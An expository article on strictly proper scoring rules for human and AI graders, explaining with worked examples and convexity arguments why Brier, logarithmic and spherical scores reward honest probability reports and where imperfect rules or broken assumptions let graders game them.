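# Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Graders: How They Reward Honest Judgements, and Where Graders Can Still Game Them

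## Why graders misreport, and what a scoring rule is

A scoring rule is a function that takes a stated probability and the outcome, once it is known, and returns a number. The rule is strictly proper if a person can get the highest expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea from its origin in meteorology to economics, where experimenters use such rules to find out what people believe, and to public forecasting tournaments. The idea applies equally to graders, the people and AI models who judge other models' answers. Developers use those judgements to test and train models, so a grader who misstates a judgement introduces an error into that testing or training.

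Suppose an organiser shows a grader an item (a maths question and a language model's answer) and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. The grader forms a belief, say 0.7, and then chooses a probability to write down, which is the report. The organiser sees the report but not the belief. Later, a scoring rule computes a score from the report and a reference label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The grader does not know the label when reporting, so they can only consider the expected score: 0.7 times the score if the answer is correct, plus 0.3 times the score if it is incorrect.

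*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in a classroom, where students predict whether their classmates' homework is correct and the instructor checks some of the submissions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, each model is asked to choose one of four options and grade itself by giving a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its choice is right.

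### Paying for a belief of 0.7

Much labelling work pays graders the same amount per task whatever they report. In typical crowdsourcing, as Shah and Zhou (2014) observed in *Double or Nothing*, workers earn in proportion to the number of tasks they complete, so they answer questions they are unsure of, and some answer at random for the money.

Paying graders for correct yes-or-no labels rewards honest answers but does not reveal how confident the graders are. Suppose the organiser pays 1 if the answer matches the reference label and 0 if it does not. A grader with a belief of 0.7 expects to earn 0.7 by answering "yes" and 0.3 by answering "no", so the grader answers "yes". Graders with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 would also both answer "yes", so the organiser cannot tell which item deserves a second look. Asking for a probability does not help if the pay still depends only on which side of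 one half the report falls. For a grader with a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.55, 0.7 and 1 all earn 0.7 in expectation, so the grader has no reason to prefer the true one.

A linear score does not fix this. It awards q if the answer is correct and 1 − q if it is not, where q is the reported probability that the answer is correct. For a grader whose belief is 0.7, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. An honest report earns 0.58 on average, while a claim of certainty earns 0.70. Graders therefore maximise their expected score by reporting 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. In one respect this is worse than rewarding labels, because the organiser receives numbers that look like probabilities but contain only a yes or a no. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) singles out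 the linear score as a rule that fails despite its intuitive appeal.

The Brier score penalises the square of the error. The form used here is 1 − (q − y)², where y is the reference label. At a belief of 0.7, its expected value is 1 − 0.7(1 − q)² − 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.79 − (q − 0.7)², so the expected score is highest when q = 0.7. The table gives the expected score of several reports for a grader with this belief. Only comparisons down a column matter, because the organiser chooses the rule and the grader can change only the report.

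| Report | Pay for a correct yes/no label | Linear score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He argued that, under his score, forecasters gain nothing by giving only probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them.

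People respond to the difference between these rules. In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) had 48 Princeton students watch recorded rounds of a simple two-player game and state the probability of a player's next move, 35 times each. A third of the students were paid by the linear score, a third by the quadratic score (the Brier score in the form above), and a third by a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability placed on the move that occurred. The linear group's forecasts were closer to 0 and 1 than the others', as the theory predicts, and matched the observed frequencies poorly. The quadratic and logarithmic groups also differed significantly from each other, which the theory does not predict, since both rules make honesty optimal.

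Graders may take a while to start exploiting a flawed rule. In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) screened subjects for indifference to risk over the sums at stake, then had them forecast under a rule that rewards misreporting. Over many periods the subjects behaved as predicted, but inexperienced ones sometimes missed the best strategy at the start. An organiser who tests a flawed pay scheme in a short pilot could therefore see honest reports and wrongly conclude that the scheme encourages honesty.

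### Proper and strictly proper

S(q, y) is the score for report q when the label is y, and p is the grader's belief that the label is 1. The expected score is p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0). A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery give the same definition for outcomes of any kind, and show that every well-behaved strictly proper rule can be built from a strictly convex function.

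The word "strictly" matters in practice. Paying for correct labels is proper, since an honest report is never worse than another, but it is not strictly proper, because accuracy depends only on the predicted label and not on the probabilities behind it (*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, 2026). A flat fee per item is also proper, but it is useless for eliciting anything. The linear score is not proper at all, while the Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper.

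Sources differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that most recent work treats scores as penalties, so lower is better, and *ConfidenceBench* reports squared error this way. Subtracting the squared error from 1 gives the form used here, where higher is better, and does not change which report is best.

When a language model in training gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, it loses nothing by sounding certain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier term to that reward, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is correct.

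### Honest is not the same as right

The expectation in the definition is taken over the grader's own belief, so strict propriety gives graders a reason to report what they believe, even when that belief is wrong. Suppose a grader believes each answer in a batch has a 0.7 chance of being correct, but only 40% are correct. If the grader reports 0.7 for every answer, they expect an average Brier score of 0.79 but get 0.67. Reporting 0.4 throughout would have averaged 0.76, but the grader had no reason to do so, because 0.7 maximised the score they expected. Scoring the reports afterwards may help the grader learn and lets the organiser rank graders, but it can't give the grader knowledge they lacked when reporting.

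This makes misreporting hard to diagnose. Brier compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies in a series of 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Stated probabilities can differ from observed frequencies because forecasters shaded their reports or because they believed every number they wrote, and nobody can tell which from the record alone.

Good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, does not guarantee a good score. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% is perfectly calibrated. Its expected squared error in *ConfidenceBench* is 0.1875, which is a score of 0.8125 on the scale used here, while a model that is always right and always states 100% scores 1. The benchmark describes lower Brier values as better calibration, which is slightly imprecise because the score also depends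 on how often the model is right.

The definition also covers only the report on a given item, not the choice of which items to grade. A grader who may skip hard items can therefore raise their average score without misreporting. For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* counts refusals and unreadable responses as 25% confidence in a randomly chosen option instead of dropping them.

### What the guarantee assumes

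The mathematics assumes, first, that the reference label measures what the organiser asked about. If it does not, the grader scores highest by predicting the labelling errors instead of judging the answer. In an example from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it matches an entry on a list of reference answers, marked a correct answer wrong. One method had given that answer a confidence of 1.00 and another 0.72. Against a human's label, the first method scores 1 and the second about 0.92; against the faulty label, the first scores 0 and the second about 0.48, so the order reverses. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) covers a problem that can arise without any outright error, when annotators really disagree. If six in ten annotators accept an answer and the organiser records the majority vote,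 the label is 1, and a grader who knows about the split scores highest by reporting 1, although 0.6 would describe the annotators' opinion.

The argument for honest reporting also assumes that the grader maximises the expected score. A grader who dislikes risk may shade reports towards one half, where the two possible scores are closer together. At a belief of 0.7, an honest report scores 0.91 or 0.51 depending on the label, while a report of 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever the label. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a rule can be proper for people indifferent to risk but not for people who avoid it.

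Attitudes to risk may not fully explain misreporting. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a rule that turns the Brier score into the chance of winning $8, so that anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. The participants, undergraduates in Pittsburgh, knew the true probability they had to report. Those who saw the numerical incentives misreported substantially more often than those who did not, and their errors tended towards the centre. Misreporting only slightly reduced the chance of winning. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report gave an 84% chance of the prize and a report of 0.7 gave 83%. It is unclear how far this result applies to experienced graders, but it suggests that publishing the formula is not a safe way to persuade people that honesty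 is in their interest.

A score that the organiser computes afterwards gives an AI judge an incentive only if training has rewarded the model for such scores or the prompt leads it to aim for one.

The grader must also have no other stake in the result, which Palfrey and Wang call the "no-stakes" condition. A grader who gains when the model passes will overstate its chances whenever the gain exceeds the loss in score. That loss can be small. In the table above, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by only 0.01. Palfrey and Wang wanted observers for their experiment partly because the players also earn money from the game. The observers' forecasts did differ from the original players' in accuracy and calibration. However, playing a game may also distort forecasts in other ways, such as through rationalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of money.

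A related assumption is that the grader cannot change the outcome. A grader who can influence whoever decides the reference label can report 1, argue for a label of 1, and get the full score on an answer they believe is wrong.

The simple theory also assumes that each grader acts alone. Shah and Zhou can assume this because they base each worker's pay only on gold items, so no worker's pay depends on another's. The organiser already knows the answers to these items and mixes them at random among the rest. If the organiser instead scores graders against one another, a group can agree on a label in advance and all score well without looking at the item.

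Finally, the definition takes the grader's belief as given and leaves out the effort of forming it. If reading an answer takes ten minutes, a grader can skip the reading and report the usual share of correct answers. That report is honest, because it matches what the grader believes. Where 70% of answers are correct, a grader who always reports 0.7 averages 0.79 per item. A grader who knew for certain whether each answer was correct would average 1, so careful reading can add at most 0.21.

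## How a convex function makes honest reporting the best choice

An organiser has to fix the scoring rule before any grader has seen an item, so a single formula must make honesty the best choice whatever the grader believes. The Brier score does this, but the algebra that proves it does not show which other formulas would work. Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, which is a curve that never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. McCarthy characterised proper rules this way in 1956 for a finite number of outcomes, and Savage gave the result its usual form in 1971. Savage called his own formula "figurative", and the version below is the rigorous one that Gneiting and Raftery give.

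### Paying the height of a tangent

Take a convex function G of a probability between 0 and 1. When a grader reports q, draw the tangent to G at q, the straight line that touches the curve there. If the answer turns out to be correct, pay the height of that line at 1. If it turns out to be incorrect, pay the height at 0. With G′(q) for the slope of the curve at q, the two payments are:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)·G′(q)

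S(q, 0) = G(q) − q·G′(q)

For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p + p², a shallow U-shaped curve that equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and 0.75 in the middle. At p = 0.7 the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4, so its tangent there is the line 0.51 + 0.4x. This line equals 0.91 at x = 1 and 0.51 at x = 0, which are the two possible Brier scores for a report of 0.7.

If you average the heights of a straight line at 1 and at 0, with weights p and 1 − p, you get its height at p. A grader with belief p who reports q therefore expects to earn the height, at p, of the tangent at q. No tangent to a convex curve rises above the curve, so the grader can never expect more than G(p), and an honest report of p reaches that maximum. For example, a grader with a belief of 0.7 expects to earn 0.75 by reporting 0.9, 0.70 by reporting 1, and 0.79 by reporting 0.7.

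If G is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, each tangent touches the curve at only one point. Every report other than p then earns less than G(p), so the rule is strictly proper.

The converse also holds, so every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function. For any fixed report q, the grader's expected score is a straight line when plotted against their belief p, running from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. Because the rule is proper, no line is higher at belief p than the line for the report p. An honest grader's expected score, G(p), is therefore the maximum of all these lines at each p, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. The line for report q touches G at q and never rises above it, so it is a tangent to G, and the scores for that report are the tangent's heights at 0 and 1. If the rule is strictly proper, each line touches G only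 once, so G has no straight stretches, since a line that touches the middle of a straight stretch must run along all of it.

G is the expected score of an honest grader, and an organiser can calculate it for any scoring rule. The linear score, which gives q for a correct answer and 1 − q for an incorrect one, gives an honest grader p² + (1 − p)² on average. This function is convex, but the linear score does not follow its tangents. At 0.7 the curve has height 0.58 and slope 0.8, so the tangent would give 0.82 for a correct answer and 0.02 for an incorrect one. The linear score gives 0.70 and 0.30. Its line is flatter and cuts through the curve, so a grader whose true belief is 0.7 can expect a higher score from some other reports. Switching to the tangent scores would keep an honest grader's expected score at 0.58 and remove the reason to exaggerate. The corrected rule is twice the Brier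 score, minus 1.

### Corners, and more than two outcomes

Some convex functions have corners. Under a scheme that pays 1 for a correct yes-or-no label, an honest grader expects to earn the larger of p and 1 − p, whose graph is a V with its corner at one half. To the right of the corner the V is straight, so all reports above one half share one tangent and earn the same amount. This is why the scheme is proper but not strictly proper. At the corner, many lines touch the V without crossing it. The slope of each such line is called a subgradient, and the organiser may use any of them. Gneiting and Raftery's version of the scheme pays half the reward in a tie, which corresponds to the horizontal line.

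Subgradients also carry the theorem to more than two outcomes. Suppose the reference label can be "correct", "partly correct" or "incorrect". A belief is now three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible beliefs fill a triangle with one label at each corner. G is a bowl over the triangle, a flat sheet takes the place of the tangent line, and the score is the height of the sheet at the corner for the label that occurs. For a report q = (q₁, …, qₘ) over m outcomes, the score when outcome i occurs is:

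S(q, i) = G(q) + G′ᵢ(q) − [q₁G′₁(q) + … + qₘG′ₘ(q)]

Here G′(q) is a subgradient, with one component for each outcome. By the theorem, a scoring rule is proper if and only if it has this form for some convex G, and strictly proper if and only if that G is strictly convex. The proof is the same as before, since the expected score is the height of the sheet at the belief. The only technical condition is that scores are finite, except that a report may earn minus infinity if it gave probability zero to the outcome that occurs. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result to forecasts of continuous quantities, and Gneiting and Raftery's version covers outcomes of any kind.

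### What a misreport costs

A grader with belief p who reports q gives up the gap between the curve and the tangent at q:

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)·(p − q)

This gap is the Bregman divergence of G. For the Brier score it is (p − q)², so a grader who believes 0.7 but reports 1 loses 0.09 on average, scoring 0.70 instead of 0.79.

Under any rule with a smooth G, small misreports lower a grader's expected score only slightly. Close to the honest report, this loss is roughly half the curvature of G times the square of the misreport, so halving a misreport cuts the loss to a quarter. An organiser might prefer a loss that rises in direct proportion to the misreport, so that even slight exaggeration is noticeably penalised, but no proper rule can provide this at all beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, with two outcomes, if the loss from reporting q at belief p always equals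 the loss from reporting p at belief q, it must be a multiple of (p − q)².

The organiser can raise the stakes instead. Suppose they multiply every score by a positive number c and add an amount that depends only on the label. The best report stays the same, and the average loss from any misreport is multiplied by c, as *The geometry of proper scoring rules* sets out. On the chart, this stretches and tilts the bowl, and the tangents move with it. For example, an organiser might pay $10 times the Brier score, plus a $2 bonus whenever the answer is correct. Reporting 0.8 at a belief of 0.7 then costs the grader 10 cents on average, up from 1 cent at $1 times the score. The bonus doesn't change the best report, as long as the grader can't influence the label.

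Multiplying a proper score by a number that depends on the label can make it improper. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference forecast is always 0.7 and the organiser computes a Brier skill score for a single item. The formula divides the grader's squared error by 0.09 if the answer is correct and by 0.49 if it is incorrect, so errors on incorrect answers count for less than a fifth as much. A grader who believes the answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.93. The distortion shrinks when the organiser computes one skill score over many independent items, so it matters most for small batches.

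### The Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules

The logarithmic rule comes from G(p) = p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is the negative of Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Its slope is ln p − ln(1 − p), so the tangent formula gives S(q, 1) = ln q and S(q, 0) = ln(1 − q). The grader's score is therefore the logarithm of the probability they gave to the label that occurred. Reporting q at a belief of p lowers the expected score by p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reporting 0.9 at a belief of 0.7 lowers it by 0.7·ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154. Reporting 0.7 at a belief of 0.9 lowers it by about 0.116, whereas under the Brier score the loss is 0.04 in both cases.

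The spherical rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology in the 1960s, comes from G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²). The tangent formula gives S(q, 1) = q/√(q² + (1 − q)²), and S(q, 0) is the same with 1 − q as the numerator. We can see why honest reporting is best by drawing the belief as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). The rule scales the report's arrow to length 1. The expected score is then the length of the belief's arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is highest when they point the same way, which happens only when q = p.

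The table gives the expected penalty for several reports by a grader with a belief of 0.7. The organiser can rescale any of the rules, so the important comparison is how quickly the penalties grow within a column.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
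| 1 | 0.090 | unlimited | 0.062 |

For a grader whose honest probability is 0.7, raising the report from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the expected loss from misreporting by about 8 under the Brier score, 6 under the spherical rule and 28 under the logarithmic rule. The difference comes from how the rules score confident errors. When an answer is incorrect, reports of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 earn Brier scores of 0.19, 0.02 and 0.002, so further overconfidence barely lowers the score. The logarithmic scores are −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9, and each further nine lowers the score by another 2.3, without limit.

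Unlimited penalties are hard to turn into pay, and one grader's typing error can outweigh all the other scores in a batch. Setting a minimum score limits the penalty but gives some graders a reason to exaggerate. If the organiser never lets a logarithmic score fall below −3, a grader with a belief of 0.9 expects −0.325 from an honest report and −0.300 from claiming certainty. Every grader with a belief above about 0.87 does best by reporting 1. Limiting the reports instead is much safer. If graders may only report probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the worst possible score is −4.6, honesty remains the best choice for any belief in that range, and a grader with a more extreme belief does best by reporting the nearest permitted value. The Brier and spherical rules need no such limit because their scores stay between 0 and 1. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting sites Good Judgement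 Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score respectively.

With three or more possible labels, the rules also differ in how much of the report affects the score. Suppose one grader gives "correct" a probability of 0.6, "partly correct" 0.2 and "incorrect" 0.2. Another gives "correct" 0.6 and "partly correct" 0.4. If the label is "correct", both get the same logarithmic score, ln 0.6. The Brier score for several labels, which sums the squared errors over all of them, gives the first report a penalty of 0.24 and the second 0.32. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, describe this as a preference for probability spread evenly among the wrong labels. The spherical rule also gives the more even spread a better score.

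Apart from rescaling, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule for three or more labels that depends only on the probability given to the label that occurred. Earlier proofs assumed that the score was a smooth function of this probability, but McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* showed that the assumption is unnecessary. The statistician José Bernardo defended this property, arguing that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that atmospheric scientists want credit for near misses. The same question arises for ratings. Suppose a reference rating is five stars and two graders both gave five stars a probability of 0.6, but one put the remaining 0.4 on four stars and the other put it on one star. Both graders get the same logarithmic score and the same Brier score. The ranked probability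 score, a strictly proper rule for ordered labels that Hilfiker and colleagues also cover, sums squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so it gives the first grader a penalty of 0.16 and the second a penalty of 0.64. All these rules reward honesty equally well, so the choice among them affects only which mistakes are penalized more.

### A scoring rule as a set of bets

For yes-or-no labels, we can also think of a scoring rule as a set of tickets that the organiser sells on an answer. Each ticket pays 1 if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise, and the prices run from 0 to 1. A grader that reports q buys every ticket priced below q. If it believes the answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, it expects to gain 0.1 on a ticket priced at 0.6 and to lose 0.1 on one priced at 0.8. It therefore does best by buying every ticket priced below 0.7 and none priced above, which it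 can do only by reporting 0.7.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a way of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two decisions as special cases. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery give, his theorem says that, under mild continuity conditions, a rule for two outcomes is proper exactly when it is a weighted mixture of bets like these:

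S(q, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ (1 − t)·w(t) dt, for t from q to 1

S(q, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫ t·w(t) dt, for t from 0 to q

Here w(t) is the number of tickets on sale around price t. If the answer is correct, the grader loses the profit on every ticket they declined, and if it is incorrect, they lose the price of every ticket they bought. When G is smooth, w(t) is its curvature, the second derivative G″(t). For the Brier score in the form used here, w(t) is 2 at every price. A grader who believes the answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct but reports 0.9 buys the extra tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.9. There are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of these tickets, and the grader's expected loss averages 0.1 per ticket, so the total expected loss is 0.04, as in the table.

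The rule is strictly proper if there are some tickets in every price range, however narrow. The scheme that pays for correct yes-or-no labels sells tickets at only one price, one half, so it reveals only a yes or a no. Similarly, if no tickets cost between 0.8 and 0.9, graders whose beliefs fall in that range have no reason to report them precisely.

Each price also corresponds to a decision that someone might base on the report. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the organiser should accept only answers with a probability above 0.9, and the tickets priced around 0.9 reward graders for being on the right side of that threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule has w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at one half and about 21 at 0.95. The spherical rule gives less weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, with about 2.8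 at one half and 1.2 at 0.95. An organiser who mostly needs to separate nearly certain answers from likely ones therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule, or to choose the weights directly and calculate the scores from the integrals above. If the total reward stays the same, moving weight to one threshold reduces the reward for precision elsewhere.

The weights can also change which of two imperfect graders ranks higher. Suppose 90% of the answers in a batch are correct, and one grader reports 0.99 for all of them while another reports 0.70. Relative to a report of 0.90, the first loses 0.008 under the Brier score and the second loses 0.040, so the overconfident grader ranks higher. Under the logarithmic rule they lose 0.144 and 0.116, so the cautious grader ranks higher. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data. Strict propriety guarantees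 that an ideal forecaster comes first but does not determine the order of the rest, so an organiser who ranks graders should choose the rule before seeing the results.

### Calibration is only part of the score

A grader's average score depends partly on calibration and partly on how well they separate good answers from bad ones. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to split the two. For the Brier score, group the items by report. Write r for the share of all answers that are correct, and f for the share that are correct within a group. Then, averaging over all items:

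mean squared error = r(1 − r) − average of (f − r)² + average of (q − f)²

The first term depends only on the batch of items. The middle term is subtracted, so it rewards informativeness, which is how much the groups differ in how often their answers are correct. The last term is miscalibration, the gap between what the grader stated and what happened. The same split works for any proper rule, with the rule's own Bregman divergence in place of the squared differences.

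Suppose half the items in a large batch are 95% likely to be correct and the other half 45% likely, so 70% are correct overall. The table compares three graders.

| Reports for the two halves | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1475 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 0.99 and 0.40 | 0.0021 | 0.0625 | 0.1496 |

The grader who reports 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers are correct, and doesn't need to read any of them. If the organiser pays for calibration alone, this grader earns as much as the one who separated the two halves correctly, and more than the one who separated them but was slightly too extreme. The Brier score ranks the grader who always reports 0.7 last of the three.

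A grader who does read the answers can also manipulate a calibration measure if they learn the labels as they go. Suppose they have reported 0.7 for ten answers and only four were correct. They can repair this record by reporting 0.7 for ten more answers that they know are correct, which brings the group to 14 correct out of 20, or exactly 70%. Under the Brier score, each of these ten false reports loses 0.09, and earlier items cannot make up for the loss because the rule scores every item separately.

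The convex curve that makes honesty the best choice also rewards informativeness. An honest grader who can tell the two halves apart gets the average of G(0.95) and G(0.45), which is 0.8525 for the Brier score. An honest grader who can't tell them apart gets G(0.7), or 0.79. On a strictly convex curve, the average height at two different points is always greater than the height at their midpoint, so every strictly proper rule gives a higher average score to a grader who can tell the items apart.

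An organiser with enough labelled items can often correct miscalibration afterwards. If answers that a grader rated 0.99 turn out to be correct 95% of the time, the organiser can read future reports of 0.99 as 0.95, provided the grader keeps reporting in the same way. But if the grader reports 0.7 for every item, no such correction can recover the difference between the two halves.

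## Matching the score to the question the grader is asked

Grading forms usually ask for one rating, such as a number of stars, or a choice between two answers. They rarely ask for a probability for each possible label. The grader's belief is spread over several labels, so the grader has to reduce it to a single report. The scoring rule determines which summary of that belief gets the highest expected score. If the instructions ask for a different summary, the grader must either ignore them or accept a lower expected score.

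### Three honest ratings from one belief

Suppose an expert will rate an answer from 1 to 5. The answer is well written but breaks a formatting rule that some experts consider disqualifying, so a grader assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 to ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows how several reports would do under three common scores. Lower is better for the two errors, and higher is better for exact matches.

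| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.85 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 3.25 | 2.79 | 1.53 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.35 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 5.85 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

Under squared error, the best report is the mean, 3.25. Under absolute error, it is the median, 4. A small increase in the report reduces the absolute error if the expert's rating is higher and increases it by the same amount if the rating is lower, so the best report has no more than half the probability on either side. The expected exact-match score depends only on the probability of the reported rating, so the best report is the mode, 5.

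Three graders with this belief, each paid by a different score, would therefore report 3.25, 4 and 5, and an organiser might conclude that the third was too lenient. Or suppose the organiser asks for the average rating the grader expects but pays for exact matches. A grader who follows the instructions and rounds to 3 will match one time in ten. A grader who reports 5 will match more than three times as often, and will look dishonest despite only responding to the pay.

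A mismatch can also make a skilled forecaster look worse than an unskilled one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process generating the prices always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every time. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median rather than the mean had an error of 0.86.

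Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the score in advance or asking them for a specific summary, such as the mean or median, and using a score that fits it. Asking for a specific summary is probably safer for graders, because Danz and colleagues found that people misreported more when they saw the numerical incentives. An organiser could ask for "the average rating that many experts would give" and pay by squared error.

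### What a score can elicit

A property is a rule that assigns a value, such as a mean or a variance, to every possible belief. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) defines a score as eliciting a property if, for every belief, the property's value is the only report with the best expected score. A property is elicitable if some score elicits it. If a property can have ties, as the mode can, every tied value must be a best report.

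Osband showed in 1985 that every elicitable property has convex level sets, meaning that if the property has the same value under two beliefs, it also has that value under any mixture of them. A report's expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of its expected scores under the two beliefs, so a report that has the highest expected score under both beliefs also has the highest under the mixture.

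Variance fails this test. Suppose one grader thinks the rating will be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and another thinks it will be 4 or 5 with equal probability. Both beliefs have a variance of 0.25. Any score that made 0.25 the best report for both graders would also make it the best report for an equal mixture of their beliefs, but that mixture gives 1, 2, 4 and 5 a probability of one quarter each, so its variance is 2.5. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the same argument for any two distributions with equal variances and different means. The standard deviation fails for the same reason, so if graders must report it as a margin of error, no score based on one reference rating can make honesty the best choice for every belief.

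The organiser can elicit the variance by asking for the mean as well. The variance equals the expected square of the rating minus the square of the expected rating, and squared error elicits both expectations. If the grader reports a mean m and a variance v, and the reference rating is y, the penalty can be:

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)²

In the example, the expected square is 13.35, so the best reports are m = 3.25 and v = 2.79.

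Multiplying either term by a positive number does not change the honest report, but it can matter when a forecaster cannot express the truth. In *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, Hu and Kash (2025) ran simulations in which forecasts had to come from a restricted family of distributions. The weights changed the estimates, and setting one weight to zero often gave the best estimate. But a grader who could report any pair of numbers would then have no reason to report the number with zero weight honestly.

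Another solution is to collect two independent ratings of each item. Half the squared difference between them equals the variance on average, so the organiser can score a reported variance against it. Frongillo and Kash note that such scores need much more information than ordinary ones. The two ratings also capture only how much experts disagree with each other, so if the grader is unsure what the experts' average rating is, the score leaves out that uncertainty.

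A score can elicit a property only if the property has convex level sets, but convex level sets are not always sufficient. Exact match elicits the mode on a five-point scale, but on a continuous slider no score elicits the peak of the grader's belief. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved this even for smooth beliefs with a single peak, in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* Two nearly flat beliefs can be almost identical while their peaks are far apart, so a given answer has almost the same expected score under both.

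Even on a five-point scale, a score that gives partial credit for near misses no longer elicits the mode, the rating the grader thinks most likely. Gneiting (2017) showed in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that exact match is the only score that makes the most likely category the best report for every belief, apart from rescaling and adding amounts that depend only on the label. Suppose the organiser counts any rating within one point of the expert's as correct. A report of 4 then covers ratings of 3, 4 and 5, while a report of 5 covers only 4 and 5. Nobody can gain by reporting 5 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 2, so the organiser may see few ratings at the ends of the scale and wrongly conclude that the graders are timid.

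When graders give a rating and their confidence in it, but the organiser applies the Brier score only to the confidence, they can also raise their expected score by choosing a rating they are fairly sure is wrong. In the example, a grader who reports 5 with 35% confidence expects a score of 0.77, but would expect 0.95 by reporting 2 with 5% confidence. Adding 1 point for a correct rating fixes this. If the rating has probability p of being correct, an honest confidence report then scores 1 + p² on average, so the grader does best by choosing the most likely rating and stating its probability.

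### All the scores that elicit a mean

Squared error is only one of the scores that elicit the mean. Savage described the whole family in 1971. Choose a convex function φ, and when the grader reports x and the reference rating is y, charge a penalty of:

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

This is the Bregman divergence of φ. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* states that a smooth penalty with value zero for a perfect report makes the mean a best report if and only if the penalty has this form. If φ is strictly convex, the mean is the only best report. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error.

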